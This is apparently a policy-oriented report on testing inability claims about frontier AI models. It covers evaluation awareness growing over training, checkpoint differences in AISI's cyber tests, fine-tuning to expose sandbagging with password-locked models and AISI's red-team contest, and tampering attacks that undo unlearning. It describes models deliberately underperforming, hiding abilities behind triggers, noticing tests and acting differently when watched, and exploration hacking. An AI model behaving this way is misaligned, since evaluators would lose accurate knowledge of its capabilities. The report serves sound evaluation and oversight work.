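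The rate on capability tests may matter more for an inability argument, and it stayed at zero throughout. This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI also tracked a broader category it calls metagaming, which covers any reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight from outside the scenario, and this rose on the capability tests, which consisted of hard engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the trend, because metagaming increased in the log test while reasoning length stayed about the same.

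In another test, o3 was told that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a direct reason to sandbag. Signs that the model was thinking about the evaluation became more common over training only in this version of the test. They did not increase when OpenAI reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment. The checkpoint from late in reinforcement learning took misaligned actions in 1.7% of runs, compared with 10.8% for the released model, so testing an earlier checkpoint cannot rule out sandbagging in a later one.

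Checkpoints also helped the researchers read the model's reasoning. During training, o3 began using words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever might be checking its work. The researchers had to do a lot of manual reading to find these terms. Someone who searched the final model's transcripts for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed them.

The same growth appears in OLMo 3, with some disagreement about the details. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* collected eight responses to each of 444 harmful or adversarial prompts from checkpoints at every stage, and used another model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned a possible test. At the end of pretraining, such mentions appeared in about 1.2% of responses with usable reasoning. They rose sharply with SFT, fell sharply after DPO, and then grew by a factor of about 1.5 on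 average over ten checkpoints from RLVR.

The rise under SFT came from the model copying its training data. On 6,735 safety prompts that appear in the training data for both SFT and DPO, 21% of the SFT example answers mentioned a possible test. The fall under DPO is harder to explain. The preferred answers mentioned tests more often than the rejected ones (8% against 1.6%), and a commenter on *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* pointed out that this should have pushed the rate up.

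The fall may also depend on the prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used three responses to each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. A judge categorized the responses and was instructed to choose the lower category when in doubt. The table gives the share of responses in which the judge found at least a weak sign of awareness.

| OLMo 3 stage | Smaller model (7B) | Larger model (32B) |
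|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.50% | 0.90% |
| After SFT | 3.73% | 3.37% |
| After DPO | 2.50% | 3.83% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.23% | 6.10% |

The rate dipped after DPO in the smaller model but not in the larger one, which is the size the other study tested. In both studies, SFT raised the rate, and the larger model's rate rose again afterwards. A regulator could rely on those two findings, but shouldn't conclude from either study that DPO makes a model less aware of tests.

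Heidari and colleagues also trained a simple detector on the models' internal activations. At the end of pretraining, when the models almost never mentioned tests, it could already separate test prompts from ordinary conversations. It worked better after SFT and changed little after that. Across individual prompts, its scores had almost no relation to what the model wrote (the correlation stayed below 0.19). A tester who can only read outputs may therefore conclude that evaluation awareness began later than it did.

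Comparing copies from before and after a training stage can also show researchers where to look inside a model. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic identified internal features that had become much stronger during alignment training, many of them related to fake or suspicious content. When it suppressed some of these features, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Anthropic reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 5 mentions testing significantly more often than earlier models, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

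### Whether the tested copy matches the released one

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how much results can depend on which checkpoint a tester receives. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the model starts with access to it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

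The success rate doubled, but ten runs of each copy are too few to show that the newer one is better at this test. Together the two copies finished 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, those nine successes would still split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 fairly often. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small samples like this, works out how often by counting the possible splits:

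p = 2 × (25,200 + 5,400 + 450 + 10) / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

The denominator is the number of ways to place nine successes among 20 runs. The four terms in brackets count the ways one copy can get three, two, one or none of them, and the factor of two counts the same splits with the copies swapped. A gap at least this large would appear by chance about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed roughly 42 runs of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

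A regulator still could not assume that the two copies are the same. The results are compatible with the newer copy being anywhere from slightly worse to about 60 percentage points better. Extending an inability claim from one copy to the next requires evidence that the second is no more capable, and finding no significant difference in 20 runs does not show that.

The copy tested in April could not complete the other simulated network, Cooling Tower, but the newer copy did so in 3 of 10 attempts. A safety case written in April on the grounds that Mythos Preview couldn't complete it would therefore have been wrong about the copy in the May report. Ten straight failures wouldn't have been strong evidence of inability even for the copy that produced them, since a model with a true success rate of 25% fails ten times in a row about 6% of the time. AISI concluded that its estimates can change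 meaningfully with later versions of the same model.

The mix-up also confused the public debate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some published benchmarks had used an early checkpoint, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners on April 7th was much stronger. On Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, it was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), compared with about three for GPT-5.5. Some people who said that Mythos was nothing special were therefore right about the early checkpoint. Epoch AI treats AISI's newer checkpoint as the April version, which seems likely, although AISI's two reports do not identify it that way.

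A developer could address the simplest form of this problem by giving testers a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which would show whether two copies are identical without revealing the weights. If the copies differ, someone has to judge whether the difference matters, and even a short period of extra training can matter. OLMo 3.1 differs from OLMo 3 only in having about three more weeks of RLVR on the same data, yet its outputs mention possible testing nearly twice as often.

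Testers also need to keep their access to the copy they examined. Charnock and colleagues argue that stable access lets others repeat a test after the developer has moved to a newer version, and makes it harder for developers to report only the runs that suit them. A developer claiming that a model lacks a capability would be tempted to report results from the weakest copy.

### How many checkpoints are enough

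Early copies are usually weaker than the final model, so an early copy's failure is weak evidence about the released model. Testing them is still worthwhile because if one succeeds at a dangerous task, the developer has to explain why the final model could not do it too, and the regulator learns of the success before release. The last copy is also not always the strongest. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compared checkpoints up to step 125 of a training run and found that step 100 scored best on all five of its main measures. A more relevant example is METR's early version of Mythos 5.2, which was better at AI research than the released model.

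The more serious objection is that testing many checkpoints takes a lot of computing power and time. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at The Last Ones, so ten attempts can use a billion. Running ten checkpoints on both networks would take up to 20 billion tokens, and ten attempts per copy would still not be enough to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one. The developer would also need hardware and staff time to serve many copies. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers sometimes get less than a week with a single version.

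A tester could run short tests on every checkpoint and keep the long simulations for those that stand out. AISI's shorter hacking tasks limit each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so 40 attempts use no more tokens than one attempt at a long simulation. This works only while the short tasks remain hard. The newer Mythos Preview solved the six longest of them every time, so those six could not have shown any further improvement.

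For many releases, three checkpoints would probably be enough: one from the end of pretraining, one from the end of capability training but before most of the refusal training, and the exact version planned for release. In OLMo 3, checkpoints from the boundaries between training stages were enough to reveal most of the large changes. If a developer mixes capability and refusal training, as many do, a helpful-only model would have to replace the middle checkpoint. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research has received early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, so developers can share them with outsiders.

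A regulator should ask for more checkpoints when a score is close to the danger threshold, when it has fallen without a good explanation, or when signs of sandbagging appear between two checkpoints. The extra checkpoints should come from the period when the change happened. For example, cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* repeats the first 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning and saves five checkpoints, so that researchers can see how quickly the model starts to mention tests. Outsiders could do this because AI2 had published its data and training recipe. With a closed model, they can examine only what the developer kept, so a regulator would want the developer to save many more checkpoints than anyone expects to test.

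## Fine-tuning as a test for hidden capability

A tester can use fine-tuning to try to raise a low score. If a model did badly because it refused, held back or misunderstood the task, training on a few good examples should improve its score quickly, but the same training should help much less if the model lacks the ability. Clymer and colleagues built their inability argument on this expectation. Researchers have since tested this expectation by deliberately hiding abilities in models and trying to recover them.

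### How the test works

The tester starts with a collection of tasks that resemble the dangerous one and divides it into three sets: one for training, one for deciding when to stop training, and one for the final score. A human expert or a stronger model writes correct solutions to the training tasks. The tester then measures the model's score on the final set, trains the model to reproduce the solutions, and measures the score again. The gain is

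Gain = S₁ − S₀

where S₀ is the score before fine-tuning and S₁ the score afterwards. For an inability claim, S₁ matters more than the gain, because it is the score to compare with the danger threshold T.

The final tasks have to be new to the model, or the gain may only reflect memorization. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained several models on a single successful game of tic-tac-toe, and most then scored close to 100%. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves in the example.

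A tester can also inflate the gain by picking the best of many saved copies, which may make a model with no hidden capability appear to have one. Suppose training changes nothing and the true score stays at 50%. If the tester measures ten copies on 100 fresh questions each and reports only the highest score, that score will average about 58%. The tester can avoid this by using the second set of tasks to choose the copy.

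Honest models improve with training too, so the tester needs a comparison. One option is to train a trusted model on the same examples and subtract its gain:

Excess gain = (S₁ − S₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

C₀ and C₁ are the trusted model's scores before and after fine-tuning. The subtraction is fair only if a version of the suspect model with no hidden capability would have learned about as much from the examples as the trusted model did. This is hard to establish when the trusted model is much smaller than the suspect model.

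### What each kind of access adds

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy worked solutions. It often works with very few of them, but someone has to be able to write them. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to grade attempts, so testers can use it when they can recognise a good answer but can't produce one. The catch, as Clymer and colleagues pointed out, is that the model has to succeed sometimes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is

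1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of at least one success in 640 attempts is about 47% for a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries, and under 1% for a model that succeeds once in 100,000. A model that underperformed consistently enough would leave the training with no successes to reinforce, which researchers call exploration hacking.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce some measure of error. In supervised fine-tuning, that measure is normally how badly the model predicts the words of the example. With a custom training objective, the tester chooses the measure. Taylor and colleagues used a custom objective to hide an ability. They trained a strong model to match a weaker model's probabilities for every possible next word, as well as the words the weaker model chose, and got a more convincing imitation. A tester could try the reverse and train the model to imitate a stronger one.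 A tester could also penalise large changes to the weights, so that the training teaches the model as little as possible.

Testers with full control of the weights can also use methods that need no examples, such as removing connections, adding random noise, or changing the model's internal activations while it runs. Some of these are weak. When Taylor and colleagues added noise, the best noisy score averaged 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times on tasks where it performed well, a difference too small to rely on.

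Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box access, and fine-tuning with custom objectives as white-box access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a level in between, "de facto white-box" access, at which the tester can run any process on the model without copying its weights. This would give testers nearly all the technical benefits of holding the weights when testing for hidden capability.

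Charnock and colleagues also specify that the fine-tuning should be unfiltered. A developer that lets customers fine-tune its models has good reason to screen their training data for dangerous material, but someone testing a model's knowledge of hacking or bioweapons needs to upload that material. If the filter openly rejects the examples, the tester at least knows that the test has failed. But if it silently drops them, the model trains only on the harmless remainder, and its score stays low, which looks like inability.

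To catch this, the developer could hide a known ability in a copy of the model and ask the tester to recover it through the same service, using examples that the filter would treat the same way as those in the real test. If the tester can't recover it, a low score on the real model is weak evidence of inability.

### Abilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, showed how to make such a copy. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Because the researchers knew the password, they could measure the hidden ability directly and then calculate how much of it a tester recovered without the password:

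Recovery = (S₁ − S₀) / (Sₚ − S₀)

where Sₚ is the score with the password.

The researchers locked models of about seven billion parameters on coding, mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer contains so little information. Training on one part of a subject usually unlocked the other parts, even when each part had its own password. Training on a subject they had not locked was much less effective.

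Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance on coding and code criticism, but less on mathematics. The locked model was imitating a weak model that was so bad at mathematics that it rarely produced a correct answer for training to reward.

The researchers added these locks to finished models, which may have made the locks unusually easy to remove. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as much data.

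Hofstätter and colleagues returned to the question in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), they found that fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities, but steering, which adds a fixed push to the model's activations, did not. The 2026 paper proposes that performance stays low until one particular feature of the activations gets close to its value in an honest model, so a push that falls short of that value has no effect.

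The paper therefore sets the feature directly to its honest value. Across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning. The researchers could also find the right feature with primary-school science questions and use it to recover hazardous knowledge, so a tester might not need dangerous examples. But the method needs an honest reference to copy the value from, which may be hard to get for a real model. The relevant feature also depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the sandbagging, which an outside tester wouldn't know.

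### AISI's contest between two teams

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models were locked. AISI and its partners set a harder test in the study by Taylor and colleagues, where a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to find out which were sandbagging and on which tests. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Cedar, built from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, imitated one with 8 billion on most tests unless it received a password. Oak, built from the same 70-billion-parameter model, sandbagged only on hacking exercises, and only when its tool descriptions used the usual four-space indentation rather than two spaces.

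The red team gave two of the honest models odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the blue team. The third, Yew, was the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look larger than it was.

To win, the blue team had to estimate the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and 50% or less for each honest model. The table shows the team's estimates before and after it was allowed to fine-tune.

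| Model | Truth | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. It judged only Oak correctly, and named Cedar as the one model it would deploy. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because they closely copied a weaker model's real mistakes. The team suspected Yew because it expected a model of that apparent size to do better. A regulator could likewise wrongly suspect any model that is less capable than its size or cost suggests.

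Detectors trained on the models' activations pointed to Cedar, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result, partly because the odd habits also set them off. Such detectors still vary from model to model and transfer poorly between types of deception, according to the review of the field in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

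In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could train each model on a few solutions written by a Claude model. The team used one solution per test, expecting that a single example would reveal a hidden ability without improving an honest model much. Cedar's scores rose sharply, higher than it had scored with its password, and the team identified it.

The same access led the team to wrongly change its mind about Oak. The team ran out of time to train models on the hacking exercises, so it trained Oak on reasoning and coding tasks and checked whether Oak got better at hacking. Oak did not improve, and the team lowered its estimate to 49%. After the contest, the researchers trained Oak on one solved hacking exercise, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

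Some honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the small trusted model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. For an inability claim, removal is most of what a regulator needs, because the safety case depends on how capable the model is after training. A regulator would also want to know whether the model had been underperforming deliberately, but that is a separate question.

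The blue team also tried training the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no sandbagger improved, and most scores dropped. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities in this way, but often with training material much closer to the tests. A helpful-only model is therefore a good way to avoid refusals, but a regulator shouldn't assume it would also expose sandbagging.

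Fine-tuning on the right task recovered the full ability of both sandbagging models, but with only two models tested, the true success rate could be as low as 22% (at 95% confidence). Both came from the same Llama model, and the red team had trained the sandbagging directly into them. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might be harder to restore to full ability, or easier to catch if it wrote down its reasoning.

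### Knowledge that developers tried to remove

A developer might also argue that its model is safe because special training, called unlearning, has removed dangerous knowledge. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well unlearning works in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, producing 65 versions with various strengths of unlearning. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or activations.

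The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives about 25%.

| Version | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

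Tampering brought back about 90% of what the model had lost through Representation Rerouting, although a tester who could only write prompts would have concluded that the method had worked almost perfectly. Fine-tuning was especially effective and could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps. Tamper Attack Resistance held up best in the table, but the model treated with it had lost much more than its knowledge of biology, scoring 0.12 on a conversation test where the original model scored 0.78.

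Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning attacks were usually more successful than the best prompt attacks, and that the success of the two was correlated. They suggest using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might achieve, which would make it useful even for models that outsiders can't modify. But the estimate can be too low. On the original model, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack only 71%, so a tester should try both.

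Such results are hard to compare when every team uses its own attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks and defences in one toolkit, and measures both harmful behaviour and general ability after tampering. Measuring general ability would show when a defence has worked only by damaging the model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning to remove refusals from a near-final checkpoint, then trained separate versions for biology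 and hacking with OpenAI's own best methods.

The release version scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. The fine-tuned version scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had made training data specifically to address that weakness.

The researchers then compared the fine-tuned models with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High, the level in its framework that calls for stronger safeguards. They used a helpful-only version of o3 so that refusals would not distort the comparison. In OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on unwritten laboratory know-how and lower on everything else. In outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it and o3 were about equal on average.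 The version fine-tuned for hacking did worse than o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area.

This is the clearest published case of a developer trying to measure the score after attack, and it is much better evidence than a refusal rate. But it is an upper bound only for attackers with similar methods, data and money. The researchers used o3 to generate some of the training data, and an attacker in late 2026 can use much stronger models. Because the weights are still available, the 2025 result becomes less reassuring every year. The biology conclusion also depends heavily on OpenAI having measured o3 correctly, because the scores in the outside tests were nearly tied with o3's.

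OpenAI cut several sources of biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining roughly in half, but the model's biology scores were no lower than one would expect from o4-mini, a similar model without that cut. The researchers suggest that attackers may therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. This evidence is indirect because it compares two different models. Putting the data back and testing the resulting model would give much better evidence.

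### How fine-tuning can miss an ability

Goemans and colleagues name several ways fine-tuning could fail to reveal what a model can do, and the experiments above give some idea of how serious each one is.

Attackers may have better data than the tester. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on solutions from Llama 7B, a fairly weak model, the locked models scored above Llama 7B but often far below their hidden level. Adding more solutions of the same quality didn't help. They point out that this weakens conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A tester who reports only the number of examples leaves out their quality, which matters more.

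Goemans and colleagues warn that the examples may also be a bad fit for the model. This seems to have happened with code criticism in the password experiments. Training on reference answers never brought the models up to their hidden level, probably because they couldn't imitate those answers well. Training on answers from the unlocked model came very close. The mismatch may be worse for models that reason at length before answering. Taylor and colleagues warn that copying another model's solutions could disrupt the reasoning style a model has developed for itself. Reinforcement learning would avoid this, if the model succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts.

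The training may also fail to carry over to tasks outside the examples. Training on a single science question raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but training on other subjects did not raise Oak's. How far training carries over seems to depend on how broadly the model is sandbagging, which is what the tester is trying to find out. Examples should therefore come from the dangerous task itself wherever possible. For open-ended work such as scientific research, good examples may not exist, and attempts may be hard to grade.

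Taylor and colleagues add that a model could recognise training, perform well during it, and continue sandbagging elsewhere. Their models were not built to do this, so the results can't show how well fine-tuning would work against a model that did.

### Does fine-tuning reveal a skill or teach one?

When a model passes a test of dangerous capability after fine-tuning, its developer can object that the testers taught it the skill. Oak's results show that this objection can be partly right. The password raised Oak's hacking score by 13 points, but training on one solved exercise raised it by about 35, a recovery of roughly 270% by the formula above. About 22 of the 35 points therefore came from something other than the ability behind the password. One exercise can hardly have taught Oak much about hacking, but it may have taught it how to use its tools or how to work through this kind of exercise.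 If so, Oak already had most of the underlying skill, but no tester had elicited it.

The number of examples is probably the best guide to whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it. If one or two examples produce a large gain, the model almost certainly had the ability already. If the gain takes thousands of expert solutions and grows steadily with each batch, much of it is new learning. The content of the examples also matters. The fine-tuning attacks in the unlearning experiments used biology papers, so some relearning is possible, though 16 steps leave little time for it. Relearning is less of a concern when an honest value is grafted into the activations, because that method uses primary-school science questions, which can't teach a model about bioweapons.

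Whether the distinction matters depends on who can change the model.

| Situation | Does a skill learned in fine-tuning count? |
|---|---|
| Published weights | Yes, up to what an attacker could afford |
| Closed weights that someone might steal | Yes, for anyone able to steal and train them |
| Closed weights with a public fine-tuning service | Yes, as far as the service's filters allow |
| Secure weights and no fine-tuning by users | Only as a cautious estimate of what better prompts could do |

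The objection that fine-tuning may have taught the skill rather than revealed it fails for published weights, because an attacker can use the skill either way. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to the end of refusals and partly to increased capability, and both count towards their worst case. *TamperBench* puts the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones and notes that cheap methods have made tampering easier. A closed model can be open to similar misuse if its developer sells fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues mention GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure service.

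The objection is strongest for a closed model with secure weights. A regulator that blocked such a model because it passed a capability test after training on 10,000 expert solutions would be judging a version that no user could get. But a gain from a handful of examples is still hard to dismiss, because a user could paste the same examples into a prompt. The tester can check whether this produces a similar gain by giving the examples to the original model in a prompt.

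As Clymer and colleagues define it, an inability argument has to hold even if anyone can download the model. A developer that dismisses fine-tuned results because outsiders can't fine-tune the model is therefore relying partly on keeping the weights secure, which is a control argument and needs its own evidence.

The objection that fine-tuning taught the skill rather than revealed it applies only when the model passes. If the model still fails after good training on the right task, the tester has neither found the skill nor managed to teach it.

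### How often developers do it

Developers use task-specific fine-tuning in safety tests less often than its effectiveness would suggest. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee who reviewed public reports, found that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for particular dangerous tasks, and that there was limited evidence it was doing so. A commenter who had worked on early dangerous-capability tests recalled telling colleagues in 2022 that the tests would be "worse than useless" without fine-tuning. Everyone agreed that it would be added eventually, but it still wasn't the norm almost three years later.

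Another commenter objected that nobody can test the most capable version of a model before release, because users keep building better scaffolding afterwards. That is true, but it is a reason to leave a margin above the fine-tuned score rather than to skip fine-tuning. A reply added that companies sometimes have specialised versions for internal use and don't seem to test those either.

The gpt-oss work shows that OpenAI has carried out its commitment at least once, before publishing a model's weights. Other developers of open models had done less. Wallace and colleagues write that developers of recent open models estimated possible harm from how often the published version refused unsafe prompts, and Che and colleagues found no report that Meta had tried tampering with Llama 2 or Llama 3 before release. These accounts date from 2025 or earlier, and practice may have improved since.

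A regulator reading a system card should also check what "fine-tuned" means, because it may mean only that the developer trained the model not to refuse. A useful report would state the training task, the source and number of examples, and the scores before and after fine-tuning.

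## What American and British government testers have received

To check an inability claim about a closed model, a government has to get the right version from the developer. American and British developers mostly provide access through voluntary agreements, so it varies by model and can change with politics. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that began as the US AI Safety Institute. Its British counterpart is AISI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has also tested public chatbots without telling their developers.

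The table shows what testers and developers have disclosed about access in some of these evaluations. If a row does not list a kind of access, the developer may still have given it.

| Model | Tester and date | Disclosed access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 | The American and British institutes together, 2024 | Access before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI, 2025 | Less than a week of testing |
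| More than 40 evaluations, models mostly unnamed | CAISI, up to May 2026 | Often a version with reduced or no safeguards; some models still unreleased |
| Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT | GAO, spring 2026 | The public products with safeguards on; under 12 hours each |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI, April and May 2026 | Two checkpoints; ten attempts by each at a 32-step simulated attack |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI, September 2026 | A pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off |

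Only the Astra row links a named model to a particular safeguard that the developer had turned off. Someone reviewing a safety case needs that link, because knowing that testers often get unprotected versions doesn't help much if nobody will say whether they got one of the model under review.

### CAISI's agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let it evaluate models before and after release and do research with the companies.

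The best public evidence on which versions CAISI receives is one sentence in an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST says that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards" so that CAISI can thoroughly evaluate abilities that matter for national security. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

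This is good evidence that CAISI gets pre-safeguard models, but the details are unclear. "Frequently" could mean most evaluations or a sizeable minority. "Reduced or removed" could describe an account with a few exemptions from safeguards, the finished weights without classifiers, or a helpful-only model, and these can give very different results. The count of 40 also seems to include assessments after release. The announcement does not mention checkpoints or fine-tuning.

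CAISI's tests could be better than a developer's own because the agreements allow testing in classified environments and let evaluators from other parts of the government take part. An American agency may have a private database of vulnerabilities, like the one Goemans and colleagues imagined a state attacker using, and could in principle lend it to CAISI for the test. But outsiders could not check the result.

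CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story. If CAISI had that budget throughout the 20 months between the first agreements and the May announcement, and spent all of it on 40 evaluations, each would have cost about $400,000, though developers may have paid for the computing. The attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined for gpt-oss had a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The average CAISI evaluation therefore probably involved much less effort than that attacker could make.

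CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed that person within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs CAISI on an acting basis, and it has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

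In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) covered the White House's recent request that CAISI officials report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Either way, an unpublished evaluation helps only the officials who can read it, so a state regulator or foreign government that wants to check the same inability claim has to run its own tests.

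### The secret framework for testing hacking ability

The White House set up a separate arrangement through an executive order signed on June 2, 2026. Developers can volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and officials had debated making government approval compulsory, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. Under the order, the National Security Agency and other agencies must work with developers on standards for deciding which models qualify. The order did not specify the safety tests.

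Officials finished the framework by their August 1 deadline. Its tests are meant to measure a model's offensive hacking abilities before public release, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what else the framework contains, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. The White House did arrange [a meeting with industry partners to discuss it], according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

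The secrecy has continued. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the government to publish the framework. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview. Companies do not have to reveal whether they take part or how their models perform, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for review. The administration later refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The non-profit had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act.

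The government has reasonable grounds for keeping the tasks secret. A developer that knew them could train its model on them, and an attacker could learn which skills worry the government most. But the government could disclose its terms of access, such as whether it asks for a helpful-only model or whether testers may fine-tune, without revealing the tasks. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a low score under the framework would support an inability claim or only show that the model refused.

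The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer can offer fewer. A developer that hands over a model a month before release may also keep training it, in which case the government has tested an intermediate checkpoint. A result from the first day of the window therefore needs to be checked on the final version before anyone relies on it.

### What AISI asks for

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has been much clearer about what it needs. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after about a year of testing, its staff ask for a helpful-only version of the model as well as the version the developer will release. They also want to be able to switch safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model through the developer's interface. They call it essential to draw out a model's full capabilities as far as possible, to judge both the risk and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

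The list does not include checkpoints, but AISI suggests testing a model at several points in its life, for example when it overtakes the best existing model while still in training. AISI has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier stand-in that is similar enough to the final model, though it admits that nobody has settled how to define "similar enough". The definition matters because checkpoints of the same model can differ in ability. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that the April copy could not.

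AISI also wants regular technical discussions with the developer's own evaluators during testing. They know which prompts and tools bring out the model's best work, so consulting them takes little effort and reduces under-elicitation. AISI also wants guarantees that the developer will not log the tests. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the next round of scores hard to interpret.

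AISI describes three tiers of testing:

| Tier | Main work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
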